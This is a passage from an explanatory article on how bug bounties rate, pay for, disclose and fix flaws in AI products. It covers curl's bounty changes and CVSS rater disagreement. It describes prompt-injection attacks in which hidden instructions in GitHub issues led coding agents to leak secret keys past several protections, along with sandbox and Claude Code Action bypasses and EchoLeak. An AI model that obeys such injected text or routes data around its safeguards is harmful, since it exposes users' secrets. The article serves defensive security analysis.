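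Anthropic did not explain the amount, but its best defence is probably how it expects customers to use the tool. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its documentation says that projects should use the tool only on pull requests they trust, and recommends a setting that requires a person to approve outside contributions before any job runs. GitHub Actions also withholds secret keys by default when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project, although some projects change this. A carefully configured project may therefore be in little danger. The CVSS base score describes the damage where the attack works, not how many customers have a setup that allows it. An owner could honestly rate the flaw Critical and still pay a modest bounty because few customers are exposed.

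This defence has two problems. Anthropic updated the security section of its documentation in response to the report, so Guan may not have been able to read the restriction before doing the work. The restriction also removes much of the tool's value, since a project has most reason to check code for security flaws when it comes from a stranger.

GitHub described its $500 payment as a thank-you for a thoughtful report that had prompted useful internal discussions. That description fits the amount, since GitHub's rewards for High flaws start at $10,000, but it fits the attack less well. GitHub had built three protections against key theft: it removed secrets from part of the agent's environment, scanned the agent's changes for secrets, and limited its network connections. Guan got past all three, and a person who assigns an issue with invisible instructions has not knowingly trusted them, so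 the attack seems to fall under the exception to GitHub's shared responsibility rule.

Google's $1,337 was also a standard amount in its abuse program for flaws of medium impact and medium probability, among others. Google may have judged this report the same way, but it has not published its reasoning.

Reports of equal severity can also earn different rewards for more ordinary reasons. Google pays less for the same attack on a less important product, and Microsoft pays a tenth of the usual reward for an incomplete report. A program may also leave a product out of its scope and reward a serious report on it only as a courtesy. These differences are defensible if severity describes the harm and the reward is the price of a report, but hackers need to know the price before they start work. An owner that values flaws in an add-on much less than those in its main product could publish a separate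 maximum reward for the add-on, so that hackers can decide whether to spend their time elsewhere.

### How AI-written reports changed rewards

Rewards also depend on how many reports an owner receives. In 2026, several owners changed their rewards because AI had made reports much easier to produce, even though the flaws were no less harmful.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying bounties on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to send in invented flaws. They had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that more than 15% of reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5% in 2025.

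By April, quality had recovered, but reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and that almost every report now involved AI. Ending the rewards may have driven away some of the worst reports, but AI tools were improving at the same time, so curl's experience can't show how much the money mattered.

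Since 26 October 2026, the maintainers have also asked hackers to report Low and Medium flaws in public and have kept only High and Critical ones private, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. A hacker's rating now affects how soon attackers can read about a flaw. Stenberg thinks hackers are unlikely to expose a serious flaw by underrating it, because they almost never understate a problem.

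AI tools seem to do the same. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that on 5 November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities, one rated Medium and the rest Low. The maintainers confirmed five (11%) and considered 36 to be ordinary bugs. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The maintainers had also raised their standards by then, so some of these findings might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

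Google kept paying but changed its rates twice. In spring 2026, it cut the base reward for memory flaws in its Chrome browser to $500, with higher amounts for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit. It said AI had made long write-ups effortless and it now preferred short reports with a working demonstration, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. In October, it raised the base to $2,000, as Help Net Security reports in *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026). The new rates also apply to reports sent after 30 April that were still undecided. A hacker who waited all summer for a decision could therefore earn more than one whose similar report Google handled promptly.

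Google now pays $2,000 for some Medium flaws in Chrome only if the report includes a fix or leads directly to one. This is a sensible response to the flood of reports, because AI has made flaws easier to find without giving maintainers more time to fix them.

The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 people in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344 people the year before. The average per person fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000, although Microsoft had also widened what it pays for. Apple limited how many reports each person can submit. The security company Bynario reached that limit after filing 50 bugs in three weeks, and then could not promptly report a high-severity flaw in macOS. Apple contacted Bynario and fixed the flaw, but a limit that ignores severity can delay the reports an owner most wants.

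### Paying without publishing a CVE

None of the three companies had issued a CVE or a public advisory for Comment and Control when Lyons reported on it in April 2026. This matters most to people who run old versions. Many projects pin their automated jobs to one version of a tool so that an update can't unexpectedly break anything. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned a vulnerable version and might never learn of the danger. Security scanners look for known CVEs, so they would not warn these users either.

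The case for a CVE is strongest for the Anthropic and Google tools because projects add them to their own jobs. GitHub runs Copilot Agent on its own infrastructure and can change it for everyone at once, so a CVE for Copilot would mainly serve as a public record.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* suggests that companies lack an established way to disclose prompt injection flaws, because these come more from a model's behaviour than from a mistake in code. That makes disclosure difficult when an owner has changed nothing it could describe as a fix. It is a weak excuse for Anthropic, which blocked a command in its tool and so could have told users which versions still allowed that command.

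Some flaws in AI products do receive CVEs. The Next Web mentions three for an Anthropic server that connects models to Git, but these don't show that companies now publish such flaws routinely. Lyons reports in *Even Claude agrees* (2026) that by late May 2026, Anthropic had fixed two flaws in the network sandbox of its coding agent, Claude Code, without a CVE or public disclosure. A sandbox is meant to restrict what a program can reach, and one of these flaws let data inside it go to any server on the internet. Guan, who found both, said it was the second time in five months that Anthropic had silently fixed a way around the sandbox. A sandbox is ordinary software with a clear boundary, so the novelty of language models can hardly explain the lack of disclosure.

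An owner also can't always prevent a CVE by refusing to issue one. Stenberg considered dismissing all Low flaws in curl but decided against it, because the CVE program has an appeals process and someone else would assign a number to any real vulnerability. A hacker could also appeal if an owner refused to issue a CVE for a flaw in an AI agent. The owner might reply that the flaw isn't a vulnerability because it never claimed to protect the tool against prompt injection, and they would repeat their argument over scope with the CVE program deciding.

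### What a fix can mean

If a program mishandles one line of input, engineers can usually correct the code and test that line. When a model follows instructions it should have ignored, engineers have several options, some of which don't change the model's behaviour. The table applies four of these options to the email example.

| Repair | In the email example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
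| Remove a permission | The assistant can no longer send mail | Users lose a feature, and data may still leave by another route |
| Add a filter | A separate program looks for hidden instructions in incoming mail | An attacker can reword or disguise the text |
| Retrain the model | The model learns to ignore instructions inside emails | It may still follow some of them |
| Warn users | The company tells customers not to use the assistant on mail from strangers | Customers may miss the warning, and the attack works as before |

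Removing a permission is the most dependable option because it works even when the attacker fools the model completely, but it often makes the product less useful. A company that builds on another company's model can't retrain that model, so it has to choose from the other three options.

None of the responses to Comment and Control fully removed the danger. Guan told SecurityWeek, for *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that Google added instructions telling the model to behave differently but left it with the same tools. Anthropic removed only one command, and Guan says another common command reveals the same information, though Guan did not attempt a full attack on the repaired tool. Guan recommends giving the agent only the commands it needs. A tool that reviews code may not need to run commands at all.

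GitHub's plans go further. Its roadmap, published in March 2026, includes limiting which jobs can use which keys and blocking unapproved outgoing connections, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. A job that has no access to a key can't leak it, whatever the model does. But GitHub had resolved Guan's report while it was still exploring how to restrict access to the keys, so "resolved" on a report does not necessarily mean that the attack has stopped working.

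### Why "fixed" needs a number

Filters and retraining usually make an attack succeed less often but don't stop it entirely. Suppose a new filter cuts the success rate of the email attack from 20% to 2%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts | Expected leaks from one email to each of 10,000 users |
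|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | 2,000 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 10 |

The last column may be more useful for an email service, because emails cost almost nothing to send. Even a remaining success rate of 2% would mean 200 stolen inboxes. An owner can reduce this number without improving the model, for instance by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages.

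Real attempts are not always independent, so the same average can describe different situations. A 2% success rate could mean that every version of the email works one time in 50, or that one version in 50 works every time and the others never do. In the second case, resending a failed email is useless, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it on everybody. Engineers should therefore test many wordings, repeat each one, and report the success rate of the most effective wording alongside the average.

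A short retest can't establish a low success rate. If the filter still lets 2% of attempts through, a hacker who tries the attack 20 times will see no success about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67) and may wrongly confirm that the flaw is gone. The hacker would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, or about 3,000 if the rate were 0.1%. The owner can automate this many tests much more easily than an outsider can, because service limits may stop the outsider well before that.

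"Fixed" could then mean a result both sides can check, such as no successes in 3,000 attempts across 100 wordings on a named version of the model. If the owner later changes the model, it should run the test again. If the fix was to remove a permission, a much smaller test is enough, because engineers only have to confirm that the assistant can't send the message.

### How often an attack has to work

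Success rates also matter when the owner decides whether to accept a report. Under Anthropic's program rules, a report earns nothing if it is not detailed enough for staff to reproduce the issue. This requirement is more about the report than the flaw, since a hacker can give perfect instructions for an attack that works one time in five.

For a flaw that lets attackers hijack an agent, OpenAI requires the attack to succeed at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves triagers from spending hours on attacks that hardly ever work, but it also excludes some attacks that are dangerous in practice. An attack with a 40% success rate falls below the threshold, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 99%).

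A high threshold makes more sense for some kinds of harm than for others. In HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic asks for universal jailbreaks that bypass safeguards consistently. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs many usable answers, so an unreliable jailbreak is less useful to them than to a thief who needs only one success to get into an inbox.

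The hacker can help the triager tell bad luck from a real difference between their tests by reporting the number of attempts and successes, the model version, and the settings. Suppose the hacker reports six successes in ten attempts and the triager gets none in five. If the true rate is 60%, five failures in a row would happen only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so the triager should check whether the model or its settings have changed. If the hacker had reported two successes in ten, a true rate of 20% would produce five failures in a row about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the triager should keep trying.

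### When two prompts count as one bug

In ordinary software, a triager can often identify a duplicate by checking whether two reports trace back to the same mistake in the code, but two prompts reported against a language model may not trace back to any particular line of code.

Two attacks are better treated as one bug if one reasonable repair would stop both. Counting every new wording as a new bug would let hackers collect rewards for paraphrasing, but treating every prompt injection in a product as the same bug would also be a mistake, as Thacker pointed out. In the email example, one hacker might hide the instructions in white letters and another in an attachment. These attacks are one bug because both would fail if the assistant had to ask before sending mail. An attack that leaks the summary through a web address needs a different repair, so it is a separate bug.

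A weakness of this test is that the owner chooses the repair. After Anthropic blocked one command in its review tool, a report of another command with the same effect counted as a new finding. If Anthropic had allowed only the commands the tool needed, one repair would have covered both. Narrow repairs therefore produce more bugs to pay for, and a hacker who knows several ways around a safeguard has a reason to report them one at a time.

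In a similar case from July 2026, a hacker named Meged repeatedly attacked Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which also runs in GitHub Actions. Rankiteo's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how the tool approved commands that seemed safe, while later steps published their output or used it with greater privileges. Each of Anthropic's patches stopped one method, and the final attack leaked secrets through a channel that none of them covered. Anthropic paid for each report, but Meged warned that paying for each bypass risked hiding the underlying design problem.

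It was fair to pay Meged every time, since each report described an attack that still worked after the previous repair. But the owner can reward three reports separately and still give its engineers one task that covers all three. It could also offer a larger reward to a hacker who identifies the common cause, which would make reporting the bypasses one by one less attractive.

Hackers have more trouble with duplicates they can't see. Google does not reward problems it already knows about, and GitHub called the Copilot flaw "previously identified". Both companies may be right, but hackers have only their word for it. The owner could at least give the date of its earlier record and the repair it had planned. Google's new policy of publishing reports that earn $10,000 or more will help with its most valuable flaws, but a report that earned as little as the three on Comment and Control would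 stay private.

AI is making duplicate reports more common, at Google and elsewhere. Stenberg describes highly detailed duplicates at curl that people could not have written independently. Paying only for the first report is still a workable way to decide who gets the money, but when many hackers point similar tools at the same product, it rewards speed more than skill.

### Flaws that stay open in open-source AI projects

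A company that runs a bounty can assign its own engineers to a repair, but many AI products also rely on open-source software, whose maintainers may be volunteers. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) reports that 49.5% of AI flaws with a severity rating were still unfixed after disclosure, compared with about 0.3% of flaws in other open-source projects.

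Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 reports from huntr, a bounty platform that has focused on AI projects since Protect AI bought it in 2023. Huntr pays hackers for finding flaws and can also pay maintainers for fixing them. For each AI project, they took up to 100 of the most recent reports published between September 2023 and February 2025. They compared these with reports on other software from September 2021 to September 2023.

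About 49% of the AI flaws were rated High and 24% Critical, while only 2% were Low. By comparison, about 25% of the 2022 flaws in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue of CVEs, were High or Critical. A serious rating didn't guarantee a repair, but Ayala and Garcia don't give repair rates by severity, so the study can't show whether maintainers fixed Critical flaws more often than Medium ones.

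The most common flaws in Ayala and Garcia's study let an attacker read files outside the permitted folder, get around access controls, overload a service or run commands on the machine. These are familiar from ordinary software, and none requires retraining a model to fix, which makes their suggestion that flaws in AI software are harder to repair less convincing. The study is therefore about the software around AI models, and the repair rate for prompt injections could be quite different.

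The comparison reports were older, so maintainers had more time to fix those flaws, which may explain part of the gap. The platform also changed its focus between the two periods, and a change in when it published reports could have had a large effect. If it mostly published repaired flaws before 2023, for example, a repair rate near 100% would be unsurprising. These are also preliminary results from a conference poster, and Ayala and Garcia planned further analysis.

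Ayala and Garcia also found that 44.4% of the CVEs for AI flaws in their data were missing from the NVD. Many alert systems depend on that database, so some projects would not have received a warning. They partly blame a halt in the NVD's processing in 2024 and a volume of flaws greater than it could handle.

Maintainers have since had far more to repair. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and disclose 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. Many of the disclosures were probably recent, so this is not a final repair rate. Anthropic also says that human review limits how fast it can disclose the rest. A maintainer with dozens of these reports has to decide which flaws to fix first, and severity ratings help with that only if they differ between reports.

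## Whether different people give the same flaw the same rating

A severity rating is useful only if it depends mostly on the flaw. If it depends on which engineer was on duty, two hackers who report the same flaw can earn very different amounts. Supporters of written standards expect people who apply the same rules to give similar ratings. Researchers can test this by having several people rate the same flaws independently.

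### Measuring agreement

Suppose two triagers sort the same 20 reports into High and Low. Each calls half of them High, and they agree on 14 reports, or 70%. But two people who each labelled half the reports High at random would agree on about 50%, since both would say High a quarter of the time and both would say Low another quarter. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

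A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Percentage agreement is most misleading when nearly all the ratings are the same. If each triager calls 18 of the 20 reports High, but they pick different reports as Low, they agree on 16 reports (80%). Kappa is then −0.11, because they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether comments in peer reviews were correct. For comments by human reviewers, they agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, a measure that handles lopsided ratings differently, was 0.81 for the same judgements. Anyone who publishes one of these numbers should therefore also publish how many reports received each rating.

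Krippendorff's alpha is interpreted much like kappa, but it works for more than two raters and can count a disagreement between Critical and Low as worse than one between Critical and High. None of these measures shows whether the ratings are correct, because two triagers who make the same mistake still agree.

### What CVSS users disagree about

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score flaws under version 3.1. The study covers only ordinary software. Each participant rated four of eight flaws from short descriptions. The researchers concentrated on three metrics that experienced users had called difficult:

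| Question | Flaw | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does another person have to act? | A malicious link runs code in the victim's browser | Yes (76%) |
| Does another person have to act? | Malicious code is stored on a page that victims visit | Yes (58%) |
| Where does the attack come from? | A malicious PDF in Google Chrome | The network (about 70%) |
| Where does the attack come from? | A malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | The victim's own machine (about 60%) |
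| Does the scope change? | Each of five flaws | No (about 60%) |

Agreement on scope was close to zero for all five flaws. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to tossing a coin ten times.

Under FIRST's guidance, an attack using malicious code on a page requires another person to act, because the victim has to visit the page. By the same reasoning, asking an assistant about the morning's mail counts as an action, which would make the email example Medium under version 3.1. But about four in ten participants said that no one else had to act in the malicious page case, so a hacker who argued for High in the email example would be reasoning as many professionals do.

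Over 30% of the participants had never read the official CVSS documents. Participants who used the documents while scoring gave more correct answers, but years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. One participant admitted to arbitrarily answering that the attacker needs physical access in order to force the score down to Low.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their rating of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants had not become generally stricter or more lenient.

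Ratings in practice may be more consistent than this. A triager can test the flaw and question the hacker, and participants said about ten people are usually involved in a rating at their workplace. Wunder and colleagues also chose metrics and flaws that they expected to divide people. But two of those metrics, user interaction and scope, are the ones disputed in the email example.

### When vendors and the national database disagree

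*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared two CVSS 3.1 scores for each of 44,180 flaws, one from the NVD and one from an organisation authorised to issue CVEs, often the software's vendor. For 73% of these organisations, the two scores for the median flaw differed on at least one of the eight CVSS questions.

That figure probably overstates the disagreement, because the NVD's analysts may leave an organisation's score alone when they accept it. Counting those cases as agreement reduces the figure to 48%, and to 16% for flaws from February 2025 to March 2026. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better descriptions may explain the improvement, since the share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%. But the NVD has had a large backlog since early 2024, and this calculation counts flaws it has not yet scored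 as agreement, which may account for some of the improvement.

When vendors disagreed with the NVD, they tended to score the flaw about 1.2 points higher, although one might expect them to play down their own flaws. This comparison covers only published flaws, so it provides little evidence about the reports that owners reject.

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no action from the victim, also has two scores. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and a 7.5 (High) from the NVD. Both said that the attack works over the network, is not complex, needs no prior access or user action, and causes a high loss of confidentiality but none of availability. They disagreed about scope and integrity. The two middle rows below show what the score would have been if they had disagreed about only one of these:

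| Scope changes? | Loss of integrity | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 7.5 (the NVD's answers) | High |
| No | Low | 8.2 | High |
| Yes | None | 8.6 | High |
| Yes | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft's answers) | Critical |

Scope affects the score more than integrity does, but the flaw is rated Critical only if Microsoft's values are used for both. On GitLab's 2019 scale, that difference in rating would change the bounty by $10,000.

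The record includes no reasons for either set of answers. The disagreement about scope is probably one of definition, as with the assistant and the mailbox in the email example. The disagreement about integrity may come from missing facts, since the one-sentence public description covers only disclosing information, not changing it. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the NVD added its score on 10 July 2025, a month after Microsoft's, and cited only Microsoft's advisory. The record did not link to Aim Security's technical account until 4 August, though the NVD's analysts could have found it themselves.

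A conflict over money probably doesn't explain the different scores. The NVD had no bounty to pay or collect, and Microsoft, which had the most reason to play down the flaw, gave the higher score. Microsoft was also consistent in at least one later case, since STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the same eight answers for another Copilot flaw that disclosed information.

Comparisons like this will become rarer. In April 2026, NIST, the US agency that runs the NVD, stopped routinely scoring flaws that the submitting organisation has already scored (NIST, 2026). Anyone can still request a separate score by email.

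### How well raters agree about language models

Feng and colleagues point out that no benchmark records how much independent assessors disagree about the same vulnerability report. For LLM flaws, the closest evidence comes from studies in which people answered a narrower question.

People agree fairly well on whether an attack worked. In *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents, three people judged 200 examples. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.775 on whether the attack had succeeded, but only 0.505 on questions about how useful the agent's work was. A triager rating severity has to answer both sorts of question, such as whether the assistant sent the summary and how much that matters.

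Judgements of harmful output vary much more. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated models' answers on a five-point scale of harmfulness. Alpha was 0.799 overall, but only 0.534 for the answers of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The follow-up, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), found that most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and that extreme disagreements were very rare. Disagreements between adjacent levels matter less to a researcher comparing models than to a hacker, who may earn nothing at one level and $1,000 at the next.

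Experts can disagree about severity. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated the severity of potential harm from a model's answers, and their agreement was no better than chance (alpha = −0.001). They disagreed most about the answers with the highest stakes, and they disagreed because they took different clinical approaches.

Agreement was much higher in *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), where three of its authors labelled 1,000 answers with an alpha of 0.95. They had first discussed the labels, extended the definitions and chosen examples. This is some evidence that worked examples help, although the labels may have been easier to apply, and people who had not helped write the definitions would probably agree less.

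An owner could also give every report to the same AI model. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 reports from huntr, mostly about ordinary software flaws. The best results matched the agreed severity level 49.6% of the time, compared with 39% for rating every report Medium. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included one worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low flaws.

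When a report left something out, the models tended to rate the flaw as if the worst were true. They also tended to treat what a flaw "could lead to" as proven. Newer models may do better. But an owner who relied on a model with these tendencies would get ratings that agreed with each other and were consistently too high, so measuring agreement would not reveal the problem.

The agreed levels are also uncertain. Feng and colleagues looked closely at four reports, and huntr's score differed from the NVD's for three. One flaw let someone change an account's email address without entering the password. Huntr scored it 8.1 and the NVD 3.5, because huntr's score included an account takeover that the hacker had never claimed.

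### Which disagreements a standard can reduce

Raters disagree for at least three reasons, and a written standard does not help equally with all of them:

| Cause | In the email example | What a standard can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear definitions | Does asking the assistant a question count as an action? | Answer the question, with an example |
| Missing facts | What else can the assistant read, and does it ask before sending? | Require someone to state the facts, or say what to assume if nobody knows |
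| Opposed interests | The hacker earns more if the flaw is High, and the owner pays less if it is Medium | Make a biased answer easier to challenge |

Standards help most when raters disagree because a definition is unclear. FIRST's CVSS group held several meetings about when a click counts as user interaction and then revised its guide. Bugcrowd's weekly review can settle recurring cases the same way. But a rule works only if raters see it, and Wunder and colleagues found that 77% of participants used an online calculator while only about a quarter used the official documents. They therefore recommend putting better guidance into the calculator.

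Clarifying some definitions requires choosing between competing approaches. If the mental health experts had agreed to follow one clinical approach, their ratings would have been more alike, but those who preferred another approach would still have thought some of the ratings wrong.

Raters can disagree even when the definitions are clear if some of them lack facts about the flaw. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts to score a flaw in runC, a program that keeps other programs isolated, after the two had carried out an attack that used it. The NVD, Red Hat and Canonical had all said the attacker needs no prior privileges, but the analysts said the attacker needs high privileges, because the attack only works for someone who already has full control inside the isolated area.

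A better report form can reduce this problem. Feng and colleagues tried a form that separates what the hacker demonstrated from what the hacker claims, and lists the facts nobody has established. With this form, the score a recent model gave the email-address flaw fell from 6.1 to 4.2, much closer to the NVD's score. The form also revealed other missing information but could not supply it. The owner of an LLM product usually knows the missing facts, such as which tools are connected and what the default settings are, so a standard could require the owner to state them with the rating.

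Two different ratings of the same flaw can also both be right. One organisation told Zhang and colleagues that it gives some flaws lower scores because its version of the software has an extra protection turned on by default. A standard requiring everyone to give the same score would hide this difference.

Even with clear definitions and complete facts, the two sides may still want different ratings. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of disagreeing with the NVD about availability were 5.3 times as high when a bounty platform had supplied the score. They suggest that hackers may emphasise the kinds of damage that raise a reward, but they did not test this, and their data covered only four platforms. If each side keeps choosing the answers that suit it, an outsider has to decide between them.

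### Independent triage and appeals

The platform is the obvious outsider. Its staff see reports from many companies, so they can notice when one company rates a flaw unusually low, and they do not pay the bounty themselves.

Platforms offer several kinds of review:

- **HackerOne** lets a hacker request mediation if the hacker's reports have earned a positive average reputation. HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations* explains that its mediators can correct mistakes in triage and make recommendations to the owner.
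- **Bugcrowd** is testing an appeal against a report's status, priority or reward. Under Bugcrowd's *Making an Appeal on a Submission*, a different member of the triage team reviews the report, and the hacker can appeal only once.
- **Intigriti** appoints a mediator from outside the triage team and excludes anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a former employee of the owner.
- **Immunefi** has one of its own triagers assess technical disagreements, but Immunefi's *Mediation* calls the resulting recommendations non-binding.

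None of these reviews can force the owner to change a rating, but Intigriti may compensate the hacker. Under its *Mediation and compensation process*, Intigriti pays up to €100 for a Low flaw and up to €750 for a Critical one if the mediator sides with the hacker and the owner doesn't offer a suitable amount within 30 days. It may also suspend an owner that ignores more than five such decisions in a year.

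These procedures help least with the kinds of dispute that are most common for LLMs. Intigriti will not help change a decision if the program excludes that type of flaw, or suggest a reward if the owner changes no code. A hacker therefore has little to gain from disputing a decision if the owner calls a prompt injection out of scope or fixes it with a warning in the documentation. HackerOne's reputation requirement could also shut out a newcomer whose first report fails because the attack works only one time in five.

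Mediation can still change ratings. HackerOne's *(Best) Practice Makes Perfect* describes an owner that repeatedly downgraded one hacker's reports. HackerOne found that the owner had departed from industry standards and, after long discussions, persuaded it to correct the ratings and pay about $10,000 more. In another case, the two sides could not agree on severity and duplicates, so HackerOne paid the hacker over $15,000 from its own fund. HackerOne chose both examples, so they may not be typical of mediation.

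The main objection to mediation is that the owner is the platform's customer. In TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes*, Katie Moussouris, who once worked at HackerOne, called the word "mediation" "kind of misleading" whichever company uses it, since platforms are unlikely to take a hacker's side against a paying customer. Tommy DeVoss, one of HackerOne's highest-earning hackers, said mediation there had almost never solved anything.

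HackerOne replied that it had sided with the hacker in 74% of valid mediation requests in 2021 and in 2022 up to that point. This counts seriously against the charge that it always sides with owners. But HackerOne decides which requests are valid, and it counts prompt payment and other outcomes as successes along with corrected severities, so the figure doesn't show how often an owner raised a rating. HackerOne also says that most mediation requests come from hackers who have waited too long for a reply, and a platform can help with that without challenging the owner's judgement.

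How the platform earns money also matters. HackerOne used to take a 20% commission on bounties, which gave it a reason to favour higher rewards. It has largely replaced the commission with subscriptions, which give it more reason to keep owners happy. It also needs skilled hackers, who may leave if they think the ratings are unfair, but losing one hacker usually costs a platform less than losing one customer.

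An owner could make the second opinion more independent by paying the reviewer a fixed fee and hiding the first rating and the reward from them. It could also promise to accept the result, at least when the two ratings are only one level apart. Some owners would dislike giving up control of their budget, but they could cap the total they pay out on appeals.

However, appeals create their own bias, because hackers appeal ratings that seem too low but not those that seem too high. Suppose a triager rates ten of 100 reports one level too low and another ten one level too high. If every appeal succeeds, the owner corrects the first ten and leaves the others, so the average rating rises even though the reviewer was right every time. The owner could avoid this by also sending a random sample of reports to a second rater who can't see the first rating. The sample would reveal errors in both directions,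 and the owner could use it to calculate and publish its own kappa.
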